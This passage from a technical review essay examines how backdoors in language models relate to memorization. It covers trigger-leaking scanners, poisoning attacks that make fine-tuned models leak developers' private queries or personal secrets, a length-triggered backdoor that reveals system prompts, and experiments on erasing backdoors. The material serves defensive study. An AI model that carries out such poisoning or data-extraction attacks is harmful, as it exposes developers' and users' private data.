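| Gemma-3 270M | 72% | 68% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 80% | 47% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 0.5% | 10 of 12 |
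| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 63% | 3 of 3 |

The trigger leaked word for word, but whole poisoned examples did not always leak. The Llama models almost never produced the planted reply in this test, perhaps because their outputs ended after the user's question, although they gave that reply to every test prompt that contained the trigger. The scanner could therefore find most of their triggers without identifying what the triggers did.

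### Would any repeated phrase leak as much?

These figures are easier to interpret alongside the share of poisoned data. Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned the fixed-reply models on about 2,600 examples, half of which began with the trigger. A model that had only learned what user messages in this dataset look like would begin half of the messages it generated with the trigger. Phi-4-mini did so 54 per cent of the time. In the code task, where half the examples were also poisoned, the rates were 51 per cent for Llama and 42 per cent for Phi-4-mini.

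The higher rates could come from the decoding settings. Temperature is a setting that sharpens a model's probabilities when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1. At temperature τ, the program samples each token with a probability proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is the model's own probability. Suppose that the model starts a message with the trigger with a probability of 50 per cent, and with each of 50 ordinary opening words with a probability of 1 per cent. Then the trigger opens the following share of outputs:

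| Temperature | Outputs that start with the trigger |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 93% |
| 1.0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 21% |

The scanner used temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. Most of its settings also discarded unlikely tokens, which can only raise the share of the most likely opening. Leak rates between 42 and 95 per cent are therefore about what we would expect if the models had learned the proportions of their training data and had no special tendency to memorize poison.

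Repetition can also explain why the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely. If each poisoned example has a 5-token trigger, a 20-token question and the same planted 200-token reply, any two of them share 205 of their 225 tokens. A model that writes the trigger, a made-up question and the reply will therefore closely match every poisoned example in the dataset. Which example is the closest match will depend on the made-up question, so even the large number of matched examples doesn't show that the model stored each one. Clean examples have little text in common, so a model can match one closely only by reproducing much of that example.

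A better control would be a model trained on the same trigger without a backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained such controls for five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Each control was trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including any trigger, but with normal answers. They then worked out, from the weights instead of the output, which directions in the model's internal values the fine-tuning had taught it to respond to. They ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it pointed in those directions.

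In the backdoored models, the trigger came first or second in this ranking, unless the planted behaviour dominated the training data. But it ranked just as high in the controls, so repeated exposure to the trigger was enough to make it stand out in the weights, even without a backdoor. This makes it more plausible that repetition caused the leaks Bullwinkel and colleagues found, but does not confirm it, because Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test whether the controls leaked the trigger in their output. When the planted behaviour was a fixed reply, their method ranked words from the reply above the trigger, much as Bullwinkel and colleagues' search did in three of the models where it missed the trigger.

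Poison that makes up a much smaller share of the data would be a harder test. Souly and colleagues backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo with at most 90 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000. If a model like that produced the trigger only as often as it occurred in training, 510 outputs would contain it

510 × 90 / 100,000 ≈ 0.46

times on average. Step 2 of the scanner would then have nothing to work with. If the trigger appeared in, say, a tenth of the outputs anyway, that would be strong evidence that models memorize poisoned data more than ordinary data. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no such experiment, and until someone runs it, the scanner is a demonstrated defense only against heavily poisoned fine-tuning data.

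The length of training probably mattered too. The researchers fine-tuned every model until it stopped improving and kept the version with the lowest loss on validation examples, which were held back from training. If those examples contained the trigger as often as the training data did, this choice favoured models that had thoroughly learned the trigger and the reply, since both recur in the validation data, but gave no advantage to models that had stored individual questions. The procedure is therefore well suited to producing the leaks that the researchers saw, but we can infer little from it about a model trained once on a few poisoned documents during pretraining.

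### Partial triggers

An inexact copy of a trigger can still set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens on models with the fixed reply. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and in some versions the vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match to the trigger.

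This tolerance makes scanning easier, because a leak that contains only part of the trigger can still expose the backdoor. It also makes a successful scan weaker evidence that the model memorized the trigger word for word. In the extreme case, the model has learned little more than "a message that starts with a vertical bar gets this reply", and any output that starts with a bar will work as a trigger.

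A backdoor that still works when part of its trigger is missing may not respond to phrases with a similar meaning. This was true of at least one of the published models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a version of Llama-2-7B. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different search method that found phrases such as "you are now deployed" for the same model, but none of them set off the backdoor. Similarly, some changes to the prompt mattered far more than others for the memorized paragraphs that Stoehr and colleagues studied. The similarity is loose, because a shortened trigger still has to produce just one fixed reply, while a shortened opening of a book passage may match several passages.

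### Completing text that is missing from the training data

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested how often models complete text that was not in their training data. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens and found 151,598 training sequences of 50 tokens whose second half the model could produce when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of the sequences.

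For every such sequence that the researchers looked up, they found near-copies in the remaining data, differing for instance in a few characters, so the model had not composed the same text independently. When they also deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the new model completed only about 1 per cent, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

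The 40 per cent figure shows that a correct completion is poor evidence that a model saw that exact string, but the 1 per cent figure shows that it is good evidence that the model saw something very close to it. The stricter filter may slightly exaggerate the second finding, because it also removes harmless text that would have helped the model predict the sequences. The evidence for memorized books still holds, because a match of several thousand words can hardly come from a simple pattern, and a near-copy of the novel in the training data would still count as the novel for most purposes.

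The researchers also showed that someone can deliberately teach a model a text by training it on near-copies. They took recent passages of about 1,000 characters that the models were unlikely to have seen, and fine-tuned the models on up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one experiment, they replaced about half of the tokens in every version with random ones. Although no version contained the original, even a model with half a billion weights then completed it exactly by combining what the versions had in common.

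Poisoned examples with a common trigger and reply give a model the same opportunity. Many of the leaked messages in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests may therefore be new combinations of the trigger, a plausible question and the planted reply. To check, researchers could delete a single poisoned example, fine-tune the model again and see whether the same message still leaks. If it does, the model didn't need that example to produce the message, and it had memorized the part that the other 1,300 or so poisoned examples share.

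## Constructed cases: triggers that release training text and triggers that need no memorized example

In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned, the leaked text was the poisoning data. Other researchers have built backdoors that release text unrelated to the poisoning data, such as a company's private data, and backdoors whose trigger and response never occur together in the training data. They built most of these to demonstrate security risks, but the results are also evidence about mechanism because they show whether backdoors and memorization can work together and whether a backdoor needs memorized examples.

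### A backdoor that releases a developer's queries

Many companies download a free language model and fine-tune it on private data. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed that the model's publisher may be able to recover some of that data. Before release, the publisher trains the model to answer a secret instruction with user queries from its training data. A developer then fine-tunes the model on private pairs of queries and replies. Afterward, the secret instruction makes the model output the developer's queries, which the publisher has never seen.

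The researchers tested four models with 3 to 32 billion weights, fine-tuning them on 5,000 examples at a time. In the best realistic case, they recovered 76.3 per cent of the queries word for word. They recovered 94.9 per cent from the largest model by assuming that the attacker knew the first word of every query, but this took about a million outputs. Models without the backdoor leaked much less after the same fine-tuning. Using the secret instruction on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the researchers recovered 39.6 per cent of the queries with the backdoor and at most 9.1 per cent without it.

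The attack works only if the developer's model stores the queries. For a query x and a reply y, the training program can compute the loss on both,

loss = −Σ ln q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − Σ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

or only on the reply, which leaves just the second sum. The first sum trains the model to write queries and the second trains it to answer them. A chatbot only has to answer, but several widely used training programs include the first sum by default. Zhang, Sun and colleagues call this the foundation of the attack. Their main comparisons vary the backdoor and not the loss, however, so we can't tell from them how much would still leak if the developer dropped the first sum. Some of it might, since one of Barbero and colleagues' models repeated questions that it was never directly trained to write.

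The backdoor seems to give access to queries the model has already learned to write. A model that has learned to write queries will produce them when it continues from the opening of a user's turn, which is how Barbero and colleagues and Bullwinkel and colleagues extracted theirs. People who use a chatbot online usually can't make it continue from there, because they see only its replies. Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared the model's reply to the secret instruction with its continuation of a user's turn, for queries that begin with "Please". They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. It was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it. The backdoor therefore makes replies resemble what the model would otherwise produce only when continuing a user's turn. It may also have made the model store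 more queries. Researchers could check this by counting the private queries that models with and without the backdoor produce from the user's turn.

The backdoor is a rule, not a list of memorized responses. The publisher trained it on a separate set of queries that contained fewer than 1 per cent of the developer's, yet the backdoor still released the developer's queries. It also did not depend on the meaning of the instruction, since a meaningless trigger recovered 35.9 per cent of the queries from the 7-billion-weight model.

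More fine-tuning made the leak worse. The researchers scored each output by the length of the opening it shared with the closest private query, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for an exact copy. The average score rose from 10.5 after one pass through the developer's data to 62.9 after ten. Backdoors usually fade with further training, and the link to the trigger may have weakened here too. Each pass also strengthened the model's memory of the queries, which could have raised the score even if the link weakened.

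### An index of stored samples

The secret instruction gives access to whatever queries the model has stored. Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, instead gave each stored sample its own trigger. Their attacker tampers with the training data or training code so that the model learns to output each sample when given its index key. The attacker can later go through the keys to retrieve the samples one by one.

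The researchers tried this with a language model of 783 million parameters. After it had stored 10,000 programming examples, a second model judged 96 per cent of the retrieved examples functionally equivalent to the originals. With 5,000 general instructions and answers, only 27 per cent were retrieved nearly perfectly, as measured by embedding similarity. Neither test requires identical wording, so the figures don't show how much the model reproduced word for word.

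Storing more samples uses more of a model's capacity. Luzon and colleagues reported in 2026 that retrieval from language models became less reliable as the number of stored samples grew. In their earlier experiments with image classifiers, the retrieved images also got worse as more were stored, and larger models could hold more. One classifier that stored 5,000 images labelled 62 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 71 per cent for a version without the backdoor. A backdoor that follows a single rule does not need extra capacity for each additional response.

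In Luzon and colleagues' attack, the backdoor consists of memorized pairs of trigger and response. It is close to a lookup table, because image models given a key outside the index produced only noise. The index doesn't have to work on new inputs, as the trigger "velmorite" does. The attack shows that someone can build a backdoor from memorized samples, but this doesn't mean that other backdoors consist of them.

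### Poisoning that strengthens memorization

Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Truth Serum* (2022) that poisoned data can also make a model leak records the attacker has never seen. According to Luzon and colleagues, the attacker plants made-up records in the training data and later ranks possible secrets by the probability the model assigns to them. The attack recovered only small pieces of information and took many queries.

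Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger effect in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*. Their attacker knows the form of a record, such as a sentence giving a person's identity number, but not the number itself. The poison raises the loss on wrong numbers in that sentence, while the victim's own data lower the loss on the right one. The researchers targeted 100 secrets at once in nine language models with 82 million to 13 billion weights.

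They counted the secrets to which a model assigned a probability above 10 per cent. An attacker has at least a 65 per cent chance of seeing such a secret within ten attempts. After normal training, between 0 and 15 per cent of the secrets exceeded 10 per cent probability, depending on the model. After poisoning, all of them did, and at least 99 per cent of them had a probability above 50 per cent.

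These results assume an attacker who can change how the training program computes the loss. For an attacker who can only add data, the paper reports a top success rate on language models of 86 per cent in its introduction and 100 per cent in its results, perhaps because the two figures use different thresholds. Success depended on how low the loss on the secret was relative to the loss on similar wrong values. Adding more poisoned data helped up to a point, then weakened the attack.

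The model must have learned the secrets from the victim's data, because using the poison to rule out a few hundred nine-digit numbers still leaves almost a billion. This argument requires the wrong numbers in the poison to be random, as they are in the paper's main example. The paper's formal definition also allows wrong numbers that differ from the secret in only a few digits, and those would reveal much of the secret.

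Al Mamun and colleagues' attack uses the opening of the record as its cue, as in ordinary memorization, and has no trigger. It is therefore evidence that poisoned data can strengthen memorization, but not that backdoors and memorization are related. The same applies to a version for federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In that version, one malicious participant out of ten could expose the others' secrets. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (2026) also reports that one participant can extract other users' sensitive data.

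In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) edited the weights of image and text classifiers by hand to include "data traps", which are neurons that very few inputs activate. When one of the victim's fine-tuning examples activates a trap, the training step changes the neuron's weights by a multiple of its input, as in the three-weight model, so the weights then contain a copy of the example. The same step switches the neuron off, so its gradient stays at zero and later training doesn't change the copy. The researchers recovered dozens of examples, and in their strongest attacks they read them directly from the weights. If two examples in the same batch activated the same trap, the researchers recovered a mixture of both.

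A data trap preserves a record for the same reason that an unused coordinate preserves a canary or a backdoor. But Feng and Tramèr designed the trap to do this, and models that learn their weights normally may contain nothing like it. It is also an unusual backdoor because it determines what the model stores rather than how the model responds to a trigger.

### A secret that no training text contains

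A model can also learn a trigger and its response when neither appears in its training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, both made of random tokens. They poisoned the training data with other texts, chosen so that training on them would move the weights in a similar direction to training on the secret pair.

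Bouaziz and colleagues made the poison's gradient align positively with the secret's, so training on the poison also lowered the loss on the secret. The alignment was about zero between the rare text that Eichin and colleagues studied and other training data.

Poisoning less than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens was enough to teach the secrets to models with up to 1.4 billion weights. To test for a secret, the researchers checked whether each token of the response was among the model's most likely next tokens, counting at most the top 20. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a random token would be in the top 20 with a probability of 20 / 49,136 ≈ 0.0004. The largest model was tested on four secrets with five response tokens each, and the probability of getting such a good result by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵, so most of the 20 tokens must have passed. A token ranked twentieth may almost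 never appear in the output, so this is strong evidence that the model learned the secrets but much weaker evidence that it can recite them.

Planting the secret pair itself, like a canary, still worked better than the researchers' poison. They also tried planting single tokens of the prompt together with single tokens of the response. This worked much worse than the poison, which suggests that the poison doesn't simply teach the model the secret in fragments.

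The response isn't memorized training content, because the model never saw it. The training data still carried information about it, since the researchers needed the secret pair to choose the poison. In this respect the poison resembles the encrypted file that Haviv and colleagues describe, with training as the decryption. Someone who searched the data for the trigger or the response would find neither, but the poison was easy to spot because an automatic filter rated all of it as low-quality text.

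### Triggers that arise from generalization

Backdoors often work on inputs beyond the examples used to train them. The LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained it on one dataset, and it also worked on three others. Another trigger, trained to make a model classify code as safe, made it classify other material as safe too. In both cases, the model had still seen the trigger itself in training.

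In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues left the trigger out of the training data as well. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the malevolent goals of that film's Terminator. The model had inferred both the trigger and the behaviour instead of learning them from poisoned examples. It could do so only because it had already learned about the films, so this backdoor still depended on stored content.

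In *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the length of the input, so the input need not contain any particular words. One of the paper's backdoors makes a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions at the start of a conversation, once the input is long enough. The poisoned examples contained only ten different system prompts, but the researchers report that a model given a new system prompt reveals that one instead of repeating one of the ten.

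This backdoor copies the new system prompt from the input, whereas a model that had only memorized the poisoned examples would output one from those examples. The backdoor leaks private text word for word, but that text was never in the training data, so the weights don't need to store it. The queries that Zhang, Sun and colleagues recovered, by contrast, could only have come from the weights. A user who saw only the output might not be able to tell the two kinds of leak apart.

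Wen and colleagues tested what triggers a simpler backdoor, which makes the model give long news articles one particular label. Short articles got this label 24 per cent of the time, about as often as it occurs in the data. They then changed the position numbers that the model uses to keep track of word order, without changing the text. Doubling the distances between positions raised the rate to 82 per cent, and tripling them raised it to 100 per cent. Adding the same number to every position had no effect, and neither did padding that the model ignores.

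The trigger in this backdoor is therefore the distance between tokens, so any long enough text contains it. Inputs just short of the required length sometimes set off the backdoor too, as we would expect if the model had learned a quantity that varies gradually. These tests don't directly show how the system-prompt backdoor works, but that backdoor has the same kind of trigger.

### What working together and working apart can show

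The attacks differ in what sets off the leak or response and in where the output comes from:

| Attack | What sets it off | Where the output comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Sun and colleagues | A secret instruction | Queries that the model learned after the backdoor |
| Luzon and colleagues | A separate key for each sample | Samples that the model learned together with their keys |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | The opening of the record | The victim's training data |
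| Bouaziz and colleagues | A secret prompt | A response that no training text contains |
| Wen and colleagues | The length of the input | The input itself |

The private queries are the clearest evidence that a trigger can control access to memorized text. But a trigger can do this without sharing a mechanism with memorization, just as a search program gives access to files on a disk without storing them. The trigger in the query attack works similarly. The publisher installed it before the developer supplied the queries, and the model can also produce queries from the user's turn without it.

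The secret response and the system-prompt leak show that a backdoor can exist without a memorized example that pairs the trigger with the output. They don't show that every backdoor works this way. A fixed reply such as "Service unavailable." may depend much more on stored examples than a rule for copying the system prompt does. Even if backdoors and memorization can occur separately, they may rely on the same parts of the model when both are present.

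Researchers could test whether the trigger and the memorized text share components in the models that Zhang, Sun and colleagues built. They could disable the components that respond to the secret instruction and then let the model continue from the opening of a user's turn. If the model still produced the private queries, it could reproduce them without those components. If it stopped producing them but still wrote other queries normally, that would be direct evidence that the trigger and the memorized text depend on some of the same components.

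## Removal experiments: do methods that erase memorized text also erase backdoors?

If memorized text and a backdoor depended on the same parts of a model, erasing one should damage the other. The strictest test would be to erase only the memorized text from a model that contains both, then check whether the trigger still works. Sakarvadia and colleagues ran a weaker but larger test, trying each of 17 methods for reducing memorization on memorized sequences in some models and on backdoors in others.

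If a method erases both memorized text and backdoors, that is only weak evidence that they share a mechanism, because the method could disrupt two separate mechanisms. Erasing only one is stronger evidence that the mechanisms differ, provided the models had learned the text and the backdoors about equally well.

### Two kinds of planted sequence

The models had between 418,000 and 9.6 million weights. Some learned to continue number sequences and others Wikipedia text. In the number sequences, noise changed some entries by one, and the backdoor replaced every number after the trigger with a constant. To test for memorized noise, the researchers gave the trained model the opening of the clean sequence and checked whether it reproduced the altered continuation. In the Wikipedia text, noise replaced some tokens with their neighbours in the vocabulary, and the backdoor replaced everything after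 the trigger with one repeated token.

Three of the methods are regularizers, which alter training to discourage memorization. Three others fine-tune the finished model on clean data. The other eleven are unlearning methods, which try to find the parts of the model responsible for the planted sequences and set them to zero. Five of these switch off neurons, and six remove individual weights. The researchers told the unlearning methods which planted sequences to target.

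The table gives selected results for Wikipedia models with four layers. Lower perplexity means better predictions of ordinary text.

| Method | Noise sequences still completed | Perplexity | Backdoor sequences still completed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 56.9 | 100% | 63.2 |
| Five neuron-level methods | 0% | 57.3 to 69.9 | 100% | 63.0 to 63.2 |
| Durable (removes weights) | 0.2% | 58.8 | 94% | 190.0 |
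| Subnet (removes weights) | 0% | 60.4 | 97% | 109.8 |
| BalancedSubnet (removes weights) | 0% | 57.2 | 0% | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated clean data | 0% | 51.7 | 0% | 57.6 |

All five neuron-level methods erased the noise but left the backdoor fully working. Cautious settings don't seem to be the reason. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried several settings for each method and kept the one with the lowest score. The score was the percentage change in memorization plus the percentage change in perplexity, with a penalty of 100 if memorization hadn't changed at all. A setting with no effect scored about 100, while one that erased the backdoor completely scored −100 plus the percentage rise in perplexity. They would have chosen complete removal over no effect unless it raised perplexity by 200 per cent or more.

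The range of settings favoured BalancedSubnet, however, because the researchers let it remove up to 30 per cent of weights but let the neuron-level methods switch off at most 10 per cent of neurons.

Durable adapts a technique that makes backdoors last by placing them in weights that ordinary training seldom changes. Sakarvadia and colleagues suspected that memorized text also sits in such weights, like the canary in the three-weight model. Durable removes the weights with the largest gradients on the planted sequences. It erased almost all the noise, but in the backdoor test it tripled perplexity and removed very little of the backdoor.

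### How BalancedSubnet chooses weights

BalancedSubnet learns which weights to remove:

1. Give every weight a random score.
2. Temporarily set a fixed share of the weights to zero, choosing those with the largest scores (ignoring the sign).
3. Run the reduced model on a mixture of planted and ordinary sequences, and compute

objective = w × L(ordinary) − (1 − w) × L(planted)

4. Adjust the scores, but not the weights, to lower this objective. Then return to step 2.

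L is the loss, and w sets how much ordinary text counts. The objective falls when the model gets worse at the planted sequences and stays good at ordinary ones. Each weight is either present or absent, so step 2 has no useful gradient. The program therefore computes one as if the choice were gradual. After the last round, the chosen weights stay at zero.

Subnet works the same way, but without the term for ordinary text. Suppose that removing weight A raises the loss on planted sequences by 3 and on ordinary ones by 0.1, while removing weight B raises them by 4 and 3. Subnet would remove B before A, because removing B raises the loss on planted sequences more. With w = 0.7, removing A changes BalancedSubnet's objective by 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.83, and removing B changes it by 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = +0.9, so BalancedSubnet removes A and keeps B.

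BalancedSubnet's added term for ordinary text may explain why it erased the language backdoor and Subnet did not. Any Subnet setting strong enough to erase the backdoor may have damaged the model too much to rank best in the comparison.

BalancedSubnet still did more harm when erasing the backdoor than when erasing the noise. It removed more weights and raised perplexity by 14 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for the noise. It also removed more weights than any other method, including roughly 2 to 10 per cent of those in two larger Pythia models. Its success is therefore weak evidence that memorization or the backdoor occupies a small, separate part of the model.

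### Different results for number sequences

In the number models, some neuron-level methods removed the backdoor more effectively than the noise. The table shows results for four-layer models trained on multiplication sequences. Accuracy is the share of tokens in clean sequences that the model predicts correctly.

| Method | Noise sequences still completed | Accuracy | Backdoor sequences still completed | Accuracy |
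|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 97% | 99.5% | 97% |
| Hard Concrete (neurons) | 9% | 95% | 0.2% | 97% |
| Activations (neurons) | 0% | 87% | 0% | 96% |
| Integrated Gradients (neurons) | 0.6% | 88% | 0% | 96% |
| Slimming (neurons) | 3% | 90% | 25% | 96% |
| Greedy (weights) | 6% | 96% | 99% | 97% |
| BalancedSubnet (weights) | 0.1% | 96% | 0% | 97% |

Hard Concrete, Activations and Integrated Gradients had no effect on the language backdoor, but they removed the number backdoor almost completely, with little damage. So not all backdoors resist the removal of neurons. Greedy, however, reduced the noise and left the backdoor almost intact in both kinds of model.

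The number models also provide a better test of a backdoor than the Wikipedia models. Sakarvadia and colleagues held back a tenth of the backdoored number sequences from training and tested the models on these, so a model couldn't pass by storing each planted sequence separately. They describe no such split for the Wikipedia models, so a perfect score there could partly reflect storage of individual passages, each of which appeared 100 times.

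### Correcting the model while it runs

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* tested a different method, Gated Subspace Steering, on the same kinds of models. This method leaves the weights alone and corrects the model's internal values as it generates text. To find the right correction, it compares the model with a reference model that has seen less of the text in question. For each token xₜ, it computes

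ωₜ = log p(xₜ | earlier tokens) − log p_ref(xₜ | earlier tokens)

The paper's example is "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models expect "is", so the difference there is close to zero, but it is large for digits that only the first model has learned. From the tokens with a positive difference, the method calculates a direction u that signals where to intervene and a direction v in which to push. While the model runs, it changes an internal value h to

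h′ = h − β(u · h)v if |u · h| > ε, and leaves h unchanged otherwise

where β is the strength of the correction and ε the threshold.

With this correction, the models completed none of the noise or backdoor sequences. Accuracy on number sequences stayed the same, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by about 9 per cent in the noise models and 8 per cent in the backdoor models. As with the unlearning methods, the researchers calibrated the correction on each model's own training sequences and did not test whether a correction calibrated on noise would also stop a backdoor.

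### Where the two papers disagree

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* also reports results for the earlier methods. Some of them differ sharply from the original ones:

| Share of sequences still completed | Sakarvadia and colleagues | *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* |
|---|---|---|
| Language backdoor, spectral norm regularization | 17% | 100% |
| Language backdoor, loss truncation | 14% | 100% |
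| Language backdoor, Integrated Gradients | 100% | 0% |
| Memorized text in Pythia 6.9B, BalancedSubnet | 7% | 87% |

The first two rows concern regularizers. Spectral norm regularization limits how strongly a model can amplify small changes in its input, and loss truncation skips the training examples with the highest loss. The later figure of 100 per cent is probably right for both. A fall from 100 to 17 or 14 per cent doesn't fit Sakarvadia and colleagues' statement that neither regularizer substantially prevented memorization in the language models. For spectral norm regularization, the backdoor result also nearly matches the noise result (16.53 and 16.54 per cent, with the same perplexity), so Sakarvadia and colleagues may have entered the noise figures twice.

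The later paper's figure for Integrated Gradients looks like the wrong one, because the paper lists the same memorization rate, perplexity and running time for that method as for Greedy on noise. The other four neuron-level methods left the language backdoor at 100 per cent in both papers.

The disagreement about BalancedSubnet is harder to resolve. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried 72 combinations of its settings. In the later paper, the edited Pythia 6.9B had lower perplexity than the original model and still completed most of the memorized text, which suggests the edit was too weak. For Pythia 2.8B, both papers report that BalancedSubnet erased most of the text, but perplexity after the edit was 23.0 in one and 31.5 in the other.

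The later paper doesn't independently confirm BalancedSubnet's success on the language backdoor. Several of its baseline results, including this one, match the original ones to the last digit, so they may be copies rather than results of a new run.

### Type of content or strength of learning?

The language backdoor started at 100 per cent and the noise at 13 per cent, so the neuron-level methods may have failed on the backdoor because the model had learned it more thoroughly than the noise, rather than because it was a backdoor.

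Strength could matter partly because most of the unlearning methods use gradients to choose what to remove. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of the correct next token is p − 1, where p is the token's probability. Its size is 0.4 when p is 0.6, but only 0.001 when p is 0.999. When a model is almost certain of a sequence, the gradients may be too small to show which parts of the model produce it. This can't be the whole explanation, since two of the neuron-level methods that failed on the language backdoor don't use gradients.

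The scoring also makes noise easier to erase than the backdoor, because a noise sequence counts as erased if one of its 50 tokens changes. If an edit gives each token an independent 5 per cent chance of changing, only 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8 per cent of noise sequences survive. The backdoor's continuation is one token repeated, so after producing it once, the model may only have to copy it. If the edit can therefore change only the first token, 95 per cent of backdoor sequences survive.

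An experiment in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* varied strength without changing the type of content. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 100 invented customer records, using different numbers of copies, and applied Gated Subspace Steering at the same strength setting:

| Copies of each record | Records extracted before | Records extracted after | Accuracy on mathematics problems |
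|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 1% | 61%, falling to 22% |
| 8 | 100% | 84% | 60%, falling to 47% |

The method badly damaged the model and hid almost all the records with three copies, but it left most of those with eight. A difference in how strongly a model has memorized something can therefore look like a difference in mechanism.

But strength doesn't fully explain the results, because neuron-level methods sometimes work even when the starting score is high. The number backdoor was also much stronger than the noise, and three of these methods removed it at least as completely as they removed the noise. Pythia 6.9B initially completed 89 per cent of a set of memorized passages, and the neuron-level methods that Sakarvadia and colleagues tried on it cut this to between 7 and 58 per cent.

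Sakarvadia and colleagues repeated the unlearning at several points in training, but this didn't provide a weaker backdoor for comparison, because the earliest point for the language backdoor was after 10 passes through the data and the models had learned it completely within five. They also didn't match the number of copies. They divided the noise passages into four groups, with 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 copies of each passage, while every backdoored passage had 100. The model also learns the same rule from every backdoored passage, but learns only a single passage from repeated copies of noise.

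A fairer comparison would use only the noise passages with 1,000 copies and a backdoor planted with so few examples that it works only as often as the model reproduces those passages. Putting both in the same model would also allow the stricter test of whether erasing one affects the other.

Fine-tuning on unrelated clean data comes closest to an untargeted test, because it uses neither the planted sequences nor their corrected versions. Five passes erased both the noise and the backdoor sequences in the Wikipedia models. In the number models, they erased all the noise but left 5 per cent of the backdoor sequences. These similar results are only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since fine-tuning tends to erase whatever is missing from the new training data.

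### Removing one trigger can remove others

People who want to remove backdoors from a model rarely know which triggers it contains. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) tested whether removing a known backdoor also removes others. They used six models with eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. The triggers made a model switch to French or German, describe something good or bad, write in capitals or lower case, or output "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

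To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on web text, inserting the trigger into 1 per cent of the passages but keeping the normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training without triggers left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the effect. In the larger Gaperon model they tested, removing either of the language switches planted during pretraining removed the other.

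This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that many backdoors rely on shared internal features. However, the two backdoors that produce a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor. Fixed-reply backdoors also responded differently from others in experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues. Since these backdoors are the kind most like memorized text, the more important division may be between learned content and changes in how a model responds. Bouger and colleagues didn't test memorized text, so this is a guess.

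They explain the transfer by similar changes inside the model. For each attention head and feed-forward layer ℓ, they measured how far its output on triggered text moved during a removal, and averaged this over many texts to get d(ℓ). They then compared the removal of another backdoor b′ with the removal of the backdoor b itself:

distance = Σ |d_b′(ℓ) − d_b(ℓ)|

where the sum runs over all heads and feed-forward layers. The smaller this distance, the less often trigger b still worked. The rank correlation was between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model.

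Some correlation is inevitable because the later layers of any model that stops switching to French must behave somewhat like those of a model whose French backdoor the researchers removed directly. The distance also compares only how far each component's output moved, not in which direction, so two quite different changes could appear identical.

All the triggers had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. The researchers checked this by replacing one trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. Since they had chosen a pair with little transfer to begin with, the check doesn't settle whether the models had learned to ignore that form.

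### Moving a trigger's effect instead of removing it

Gradient ascent, a common way to erase either memorized text or a backdoor, changes the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted examples. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why this can leave a trigger active in classifiers. Gradient ascent lowers the score of the attacker's label in proportion to one minus that label's probability, and raises each other label's score in proportion to its own probability.

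Suppose a trigger makes a classifier label any news article as sport with 97 per cent probability, leaving 2 per cent for business and 0.5 per cent each for world news and technology. The pushes are then −0.03 for sport, +0.02 for business, and +0.005 each for world news and technology. Because business gains four times as much as world news or technology, it may become the new label for every article with the trigger. The attack success rate would then fall to zero even though the trigger still controls the answer.

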